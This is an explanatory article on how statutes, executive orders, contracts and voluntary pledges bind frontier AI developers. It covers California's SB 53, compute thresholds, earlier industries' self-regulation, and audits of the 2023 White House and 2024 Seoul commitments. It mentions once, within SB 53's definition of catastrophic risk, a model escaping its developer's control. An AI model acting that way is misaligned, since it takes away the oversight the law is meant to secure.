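# Mandatory and Voluntary Safety Rules for Frontier AI Developers: Statutes, Executive Orders, Contracts and Company Pledges

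## What makes a safety rule binding on an AI developer

Safety rules for frontier AI set out the steps companies must take, or have said they will take, to prevent severe harm from their most capable AI models. These steps include testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and reporting accidents. Since 2023, such rules in the United States have come from statutes, executive orders, contracts and public promises by the companies. The precautions are often much the same in all four, but the four differ in who can act when a company ignores a rule and what consequences the company faces.

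### Frontier models and severe harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions across the sciences and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Frontier safety rules aim at rare and very large harms, leaving most other worries about AI, such as biased hiring software and copyright, to other laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,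 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Other frontier safety laws set different thresholds, but most also cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Why the rules count computing

A legislature has to say which models a rule covers before anyone knows how dangerous those models are. Most US laws and bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about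 10,000 of these chips a year.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute also loosely tracks ability, because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Direct tests of ability would track danger more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used only as a first filter. They propose that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should help determine the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and warns against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly.

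Compute has become less reliable even as a filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the example of OpenAI's o1. Extra training in reasoning and more time to work through each question raised its score on a hard science test to 77%, from 48% for the model it was probably based on. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of the original run. A small model can also be trained to imitate a large one, and most rules then count only the small model's training. Tools such as web search and coding environments make a finished model more capable without adding to the compute counted.

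On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but also many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

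Other measures also have gaps. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Epoch AI suggests regulating the organization instead of the individual model. SB 53 already does this in part, since its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

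### Four sources of obligation

Under a statutory regime, a legislature imposes duties on every company in scope. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to government agencies. Under a contractual regime, a company accepts duties in an agreement, usually with a government that buys or tests its models. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no public body can enforce as such.

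| Source | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Cost of a breach | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every company in scope, willing or not | The official or agency named in the statute; sometimes private plaintiffs | The penalties in the statute | The legislature; a court, if the law is invalid; Congress, in the case of a state law |
| Executive order | Government agencies; companies only through powers in existing law | The agency that holds the power | Whatever the underlying law provides, which may be nothing | The same president or a later one; Congress, if the order rests on power it delegated |
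| Contract | The parties | The other party | Lost payment, termination or damages | The parties, on the contract's terms |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, in law | Nobody, as such | Criticism and lost trust | The company |

Statutes, contracts and company pledges can affect one another's legal force. A pledge can gain legal force when a company lies about keeping it, because consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims. A legislature can also make companies' voluntary practices compulsory, as SB 53 does according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* A contract can sometimes override a statute. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

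### The limits of an executive order

Presidents can act faster than Congress and have often done so on AI, but executive orders are addressed to officials who work for the president, not to private companies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. According to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), a president has no authority over individual citizens without power from one of these sources.

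The leading case on presidential power to issue such rules arose in 1952, when President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, as Richards recounts. Presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorized the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the action contradicts what Congress wants. A bare order requiring AI companies to test their models would have no authorization from Congress, so the president would have to find the power in the Constitution, which Truman could not do even in wartime.

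Presidents therefore look for powers in existing statutes. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to put defense contracts first. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of 2023 to require AI developers to report on their largest models.

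The president can also use procurement to set conditions for companies that sell to the government. These conditions last only as long as the sitting president supports them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one example, a requirement that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009.

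Export controls let the government require a license before sensitive technology goes abroad. Kumar and Manning note that one federal framework used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models". Export controls are poorly suited to a model that runs in American data centers for American customers. Conditions on federal funding give the government even less leverage over a company that takes no grants, and Congress controls that funding. When President Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that he needed authorization from Congress.

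### What a safety standard contains

Any safety standard has to specify four things: scope (which companies and models it covers), duty (what the companies must do), verification (how an outsider can find out whether they did it) and enforcement (what happens if they did not). A gap in one can make the others largely ineffective. For example, a large fine will not deter companies if the enforcer never learns of breaches.

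Verification gets the least attention and is often the part of a bill that gets cut back. Under SB 53, the state learns about a developer's conduct from the developer's own publications, its periodic summaries of risks from internal use, its incident reports, and employees with whistleblower protection. An earlier version would have also required independent audits starting in 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

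The duty can take several forms, and most of the political argument has been about which one to choose. The most direct is a prescribed precaution, where the law requires a specific act, such as running a particular test or encrypting certain files. An inspector can easily check compliance, but these requirements become outdated quickly because last year's test may be far too easy for this year's models.

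Reasonable care, a common-law standard, is the care a prudent person would take to avoid foreseeable harm. It adapts to new facts without an amendment, but a company may not learn whether it did enough until a court decides. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on this standard.

Management-based regulation makes a company write its own safety plan and then follow it. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a plan, covering ten topics from dangerous capabilities to cybersecurity. This approach uses the developer's knowledge, which exceeds the state's, but it also lets the developer decide how much safety is enough. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and a company may loosen its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

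Disclosure rules are the least demanding. The company must report truthfully what it did, and readers can draw their own conclusions. SB 53 combines disclosure with a plan the company writes itself. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have carried larger penalties and required developers to act against misuse of their models by others.

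### One skipped test, four outcomes

Suppose a large developer releases a new model without first testing how well it can break into computer systems.

If a statute required a hacking test before release, skipping the test would be a violation even if no one was harmed. Under SB 53, whether skipping it is a violation depends on whether the company promised the test in its own plan. If it did, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the fine, and the law gives the Attorney General no express power to halt the release. Falsely claiming in public that the test took place would be a further violation.

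A company whose plan never mentioned such a test is in a stronger position. The state could argue that the plan is inadequate, because the law requires it to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic capabilities, including unsupervised cyberattacks. But the law does not specify which test to run, and its definition of these capabilities does not clearly cover a model that only helps a human hacker. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the law, so the duty to follow the plan does not apply to it.

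The consequences of refusing to follow an executive order depend on how the order works. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 only invites companies to give the government access to models before release, so a developer that declines breaks no rule. If an order works through procurement, a developer that refuses may lose federal business, which matters much more to some companies than to others. If it invokes the Defense Production Act, refusal could bring penalties under that Act, though the company could ask a court whether the Act authorizes the order. A new president can end the dispute by revoking the order, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

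Under a contract, the developer would owe the test to the other party, such as a defense agency that had bought access to the model. If the developer skipped the test, the agency could, depending on the terms, refuse delivery, withhold payment, terminate the agreement or sue for damages. The agency could also waive the test to get the model sooner, and members of the public would usually have no standing to object. A breach would not stop the developer from selling the same model to other customers unless the contract covered general release.

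A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment can still release its product. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House to conduct internal and external security testing of their products before release. A signatory that skipped the testing would face questions from journalists, and perhaps from its own staff and customers. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue the company for deception if it had told customers that the testing took place, but would have no false claim to pursue if the company admitted skipping it.

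## What earlier industries showed about self-regulation and mandates

Long before frontier AI, chemical makers and nuclear utilities promised to regulate themselves, while governments required food processors and factories to write safety plans. Research on the results gives some evidence of when each approach works, which depends largely on what a company stands to lose by skipping a precaution.

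### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs a company c. If the company skips it, a regulator finds out with probability p and imposes a fine F. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution when p × F exceeds c.

In a hypothetical case, a security test costs $20 million, the fine for skipping it is $100 million, and the regulator catches one omission in ten. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the company skips the test. Either raising the fine to $250 million or catching one omission in four would raise the expected penalty to $25 million and change the decision. A single $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, could not justify the test even if the regulator caught every omission.

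Customers, insurers and rivals can add to the penalty. If exposure would also cost the company $150 million in lost contracts, the expected cost of skipping the test rises to 10% of $250 million, or $25 million, which is more than the test costs. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that Chinese firms certified under international management standards made this kind of calculation. How fully they complied varied with how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers.

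But customers can punish only what they learn about. In a Harvard working paper, Johnston argues that companies with a shared incentive to hide bad news will not give the market the information it needs, and that hiring private certifiers only raises the question of why anyone should trust the certifiers. This problem is serious for frontier AI because customers who would quickly notice an unreliable model have almost no way to notice that its developer skipped testing whether it helps with biological weapons.

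Fear of an accident is also a weaker motive when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose skipping the $20 million test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the test is worthwhile for society. But a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it skips the test. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but the worst accidents they worry about would also do more than $100 billion in damage.

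### What a rival does

A company's decision may also depend on its competitors. In the table below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to delay a release to run a safety test. The numbers are invented profits, with A's listed first.

| | B runs the test | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the test** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **A skips it** | 7, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B runs the test, A earns 8 by testing too and 7 by skipping it. If B skips it, A earns 2 by testing alone and 5 by skipping. Each developer therefore wants to test only if the other does. Both would prefer that both test, but A must be more than 75% confident that B will test before testing has the higher expected payoff.

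A pledge does not change any of the payoffs in the table. It can help only by making each developer more confident that the other will run the test, and it is weak evidence of that. A developer that plans to skip the test earns 7 instead of 5 if its rival runs it, so it also has a reason to make a pledge that might persuade its rival to test. An outside audit would make the pledge much more informative.

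A mandate with an expected penalty of 4 cuts the profit from skipping tests to 3 or 1, which makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Even an expected penalty of 1 helps, because A then needs to be only 50% confident, rather than 75%, that its rival will test.

Pledges work less well when a developer can win many customers from a careful rival by skipping the test. If each 7 in the table were a 9, each developer would do best by skipping even when it was certain the other would test. An expected penalty of 4 would still make both test. But if the law applied only to A, perhaps because B is in another country, B would skip and A alone would bear the cost of testing. In the original table, B would have tested voluntarily if A did. How much a national law can achieve therefore depends partly on how much business a developer loses by being careful, which nobody has measured well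 for frontier AI.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. Nash observes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations have imposed such environmental codes only in industries the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

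The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, though a program to save office paper could count. A board member of the trade association that ran it described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check their assessments, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

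*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or polluted more than their peers.

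Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. After 1990, nonmembers' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' rate rose by about 2. This is stronger evidence that the program failed to speed members up than that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap in performance relative to the industry was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not measure accidents.

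Emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a success without the nonmembers for comparison. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because a federal law had required plants to report toxic releases since 1987. When a handful of AI developers all sign the same pledge, there is no comparison group, and they have no public record of dangerous events going back years before the pledge.

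In another respect, AI developers are better placed to regulate themselves. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry bears the cost when one firm misbehaves. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot free ride unnoticed the way a small chemical company could among 1,500 others, and each has a large stake in how the public sees AI.

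The chemical industry later tightened the program, and by 2002 it had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

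### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities set it up after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to assess one another's plants. They had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, since a second one anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. In his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

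King and Lenox cite three differences that Rees had noted between INPO and Responsible Care. INPO involved fewer companies, government regulation limited economic competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, could punish a utility that ignored INPO. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

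This is one historical case, and the commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies and a shared reputation. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most utilities of the time had local monopolies and could pass approved costs on to customers. An AI industry body that found a reckless member also couldn't report it to an American agency with the power to license or close a frontier developer, because no such agency exists.

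### Promises that companies keep

Many programs fall between Responsible Care and INPO, with companies promising more than the law requires while inspectors continue to enforce it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out a commitment to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement.

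Close surveillance makes companies' promises more reliable overall, but a company that makes a promise only to escape a threatened penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Frontier developers have made safety promises under much less inspection than the facilities Short and Toffel studied, so the study's results give little reason to expect the least careful developers to reform themselves.

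Studies of voluntary programs also disagree widely. In the 33/50 program, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited more than 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and they met that goal a year early. But the Clean Air Act also covered all 17 chemicals. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2010) lists two studies that found a significant effect from 33/50 and two that did not. One of the positive studies, by Innes and Sam (2008), found that companies acted to avoid enforcement and boycotts and to prevent new regulation. It found no sign that they wanted to attract environmentally minded customers. If AI companies have similar motives, their pledges will tend to weaken when new laws look unlikely.

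### Laws that require a plan

SB 53 uses management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan how they will manage their risks. Coglianese and Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach suits some industries better than others. If a regulator can easily measure the harm, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can require them all to use the same equipment. Requiring companies to plan is most useful when neither condition holds. Frontier AI fits this description because regulators cannot measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, and the technology changes within months.

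Coglianese and Lazer separate the duty to plan from the duty to carry out the plan, and use an example to show how the two interact. A company thinks a review of its operations has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million, so it will pay anything less than $100,000 for the review. If the review also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix, the review's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company prefers not to conduct it.

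A law that only enforces the plans companies choose to write can discourage them from finding hazards. An AI developer under such a law would promise little and avoid tests whose results might force it to delay a release. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems call for requiring companies both to plan and to carry out their plans, with a regulator able to judge whether the planning was serious.

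Some laws have worked with only the first duty. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, though in other New England states without similar laws, emissions also fell faster than the national average.

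*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) made a stronger comparison, using data on just over 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted these laws in the 1990s. Plants under the laws reduced their total releases by more pounds than other plants and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Bui and Kapon later followed nearly 6,500 facilities for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programs, which included training, grants and reporting penalties, lowered average releases by 11% to 15%. Filing fees and penalties for failing to report made a difference only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

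These results apply only partly to AI. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, so it may follow its plan without pressure, but a developer that delays a release for more testing usually loses money. Food safety is a closer comparison, because a processor whose meat makes people ill may escape blame if nobody can trace the illness to its plant. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, and record their checks.

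Compliance was poor at first. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analyzed their hazards. Yet the department also found roughly 10% to 60% less salmonella than before the rules, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes, but the figures do suggest that a planning law can do some good even when many of the plans are bad.

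Food safety regulators could count salmonella to help judge whether their rules worked. This is harder in industries where the main danger is a rare catastrophe, because years without one are little evidence that the rules work. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) examined such industries and found that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation were too often anecdotal. Any claim that an AI safety law has succeeded because no disaster has followed will face the same difficulty.

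### Escalating penalties

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with advice and persuasion, then move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license if a company refuses to cooperate. The regulator eases off when the company cooperates again. Most cases stay at the bottom of this pyramid of penalties because companies know the regulator can escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, under which a company writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them.

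This approach depends on the regulator dealing with the same company many times. A regulator can forgive a minor spill and respond more harshly to the next one, but it may get no second chance after an AI system helps someone start an epidemic. It would have to escalate penalties for missed tests, weak security and late reports, well before serious harm occurs. The threat of the final penalty must also be credible. A developer whose models a government's military relies on knows that the government may hesitate to shut it down.

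### The case against mandates

Companies usually know much more about their operations than the government does, and they can most easily hide the hazards that only they know enough to find. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant but too few people who could judge a plant's hazard plan. Coglianese and Lazer report that its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. AI regulators would have far fewer companies to oversee, so a small expert staff could read every plan, but regulators would have to compete with the developers to recruit that staff.

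Prescribed precautions go out of date, and a requirement to use one technology also removes the incentive to look for a better one. Hale and Borys describe a strong political consensus in several countries that workplace safety rules stifle innovation and encourage petty bureaucracy. Planning rules adapt more easily, but only if they stay fairly general. Massachusetts required little more than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, a standard that is hard for inspectors to enforce. The EPA's accident rules list eight kinds of operating instructions that a chemical plant must write, which is easier to check but leaves companies less room to try better ideas.

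Vague rules make regulatory capture easier, where regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The danger is greater in AI than in food processing, because a few rich companies would deal constantly with a small agency and employ many of the people it might want to hire. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a part in the negotiations. Private auditors could help too, but auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. The risk of capture is not a strong argument for relying on pledges instead, since companies write those rules themselves.

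Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $20 million safety program would cost a developer with $10 billion in sales 0.2% of its revenue, but it would cost one with $100 million in sales 20%. King and Lenox found that larger chemical firms cut their emissions faster, which they took as a sign that pollution control is cheaper at scale. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a small developer's model is not always less dangerous.

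## Voluntary commitments from 2023 on, and how far companies kept them

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI by summer 2023, so the Biden administration asked companies for promises. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A second White House fact sheet (2023) announced eight more signatories in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

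### Eight promises to the White House

Several of the promises concern severe harms. Companies said they would have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. They also said they would protect their unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Other promises are about bias, watermarks and climate change. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the signatories on each promise, and the table shows the averages.

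| Promise | What companies said they would do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models for misuse, societal and national security risks, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Weight security | Guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | 23% |
| Outside reporting | Reward people who find and report flaws | 34% |
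| Watermarking | Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study bias, privacy and other social harms | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The wording gave companies a lot of discretion. They promised to "work toward" sharing information and to "invest in" security, without saying how much. The text set no deadlines and required no progress reports. In the July version, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were therefore exempt, and a company that never built a more powerful model had committed to very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own most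 powerful existing model.

The White House called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

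### An audit of the 16 signatories

Nobody in government checked whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside by dividing the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They took each indicator from the text of the commitments.

For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every pair independently and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the researchers found too little evidence.

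The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met the fewest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. One of the four was membership in a government consortium that all 16 companies had joined.

Companies scored highest on their watermarking promise, but half of them made no audio or image models and received most of their watermarking points automatically. Those points alone could add 13 percentage points to a company's total score. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on watermarking.

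Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The published average is 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir is scored at zero in the first and given full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Red-teaming scores were almost as poor, even though red-teaming was the first promise on the list. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the text. They were also the only ones to show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, which they did through testing agreements with the body now called CAISI.

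A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may have had good security but not disclosed it, partly because describing defenses can help attackers. This excuse is much weaker for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the 16 had published safety evaluations of their flagship models, although some of those models may have been too weak for the commitments to cover.

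The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The audit also can't show that the pledge changed anyone's behavior, because almost every major American developer had signed, leaving no comparison group. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the promises better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else.

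### Seoul and the promise to stop

Sixteen organizations signed a firmer set of promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They included Samsung, the French company Mistral AI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

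Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below the thresholds. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

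Under the Seoul commitments, an outsider could at least check whether a company's framework existed on the due date, which was more than the White House text offered. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its government only "as appropriate". It could withhold sensitive commercial details, and it could change its approach if it published its reasons. The commitments resemble management-based regulation, but without a regulator to judge the plans.

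*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most detailed recent scoring of those plans, suggests that many are weak. It rates twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word.

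The 18% can't be compared with the 53% average for the White House promises, because the 18% measures the quality of a plan, while the 53% is based on evidence of particular actions. The 54% may be more useful, since developers could reach it by copying one another, without any new research. That would triple the typical score but still miss nearly half of what the scorers wanted.

### Late reports and looser plans

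Companies' safety reporting in 2025 showed how much the commitments' loose wording mattered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, labeling it experimental, and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a revised safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

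None of these is a clear breach of a pledge. The White House text required reports on major releases within its scope but set no deadline, and a model that was not at the frontier could fall outside that scope. The Seoul text called for public information about how a company was carrying out its promises but did not require a report for every model. Even so, a customer deciding whether to use a model in the first weeks after its release had less information than the promises had suggested.

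Some companies also revised their frameworks to require less. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. The next month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. Both companies published the changes, as the Seoul commitments required.

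A safety report may have little effect on the decision to release a model, even if it appears on time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in fall 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and concludes that people determined to get around a rule will succeed if the company lacks a strong safety culture. This is an argument against relying on statutes alone as well as against relying on pledges.

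### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It provides for a public roadmap of safety work, a risk report every three to six months, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a major advance in capabilities.

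Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. On this view, a developer that stops alone gives up its influence while its rivals carry on. A careful developer faces the same problem when a competitor skips safety tests, and Anthropic has now declined to promise that it will be careful if its competitors are not.

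Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new document a plan of action that the company can rewrite at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgment. Peter Wildeford, another commentator, argued that if Anthropic does not meet the rules it wants for the whole industry, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

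The change also fits poorly with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. A company may revise its approach if it gives reasons, but this arguably applies more to changing how it meets that promise than to dropping it.

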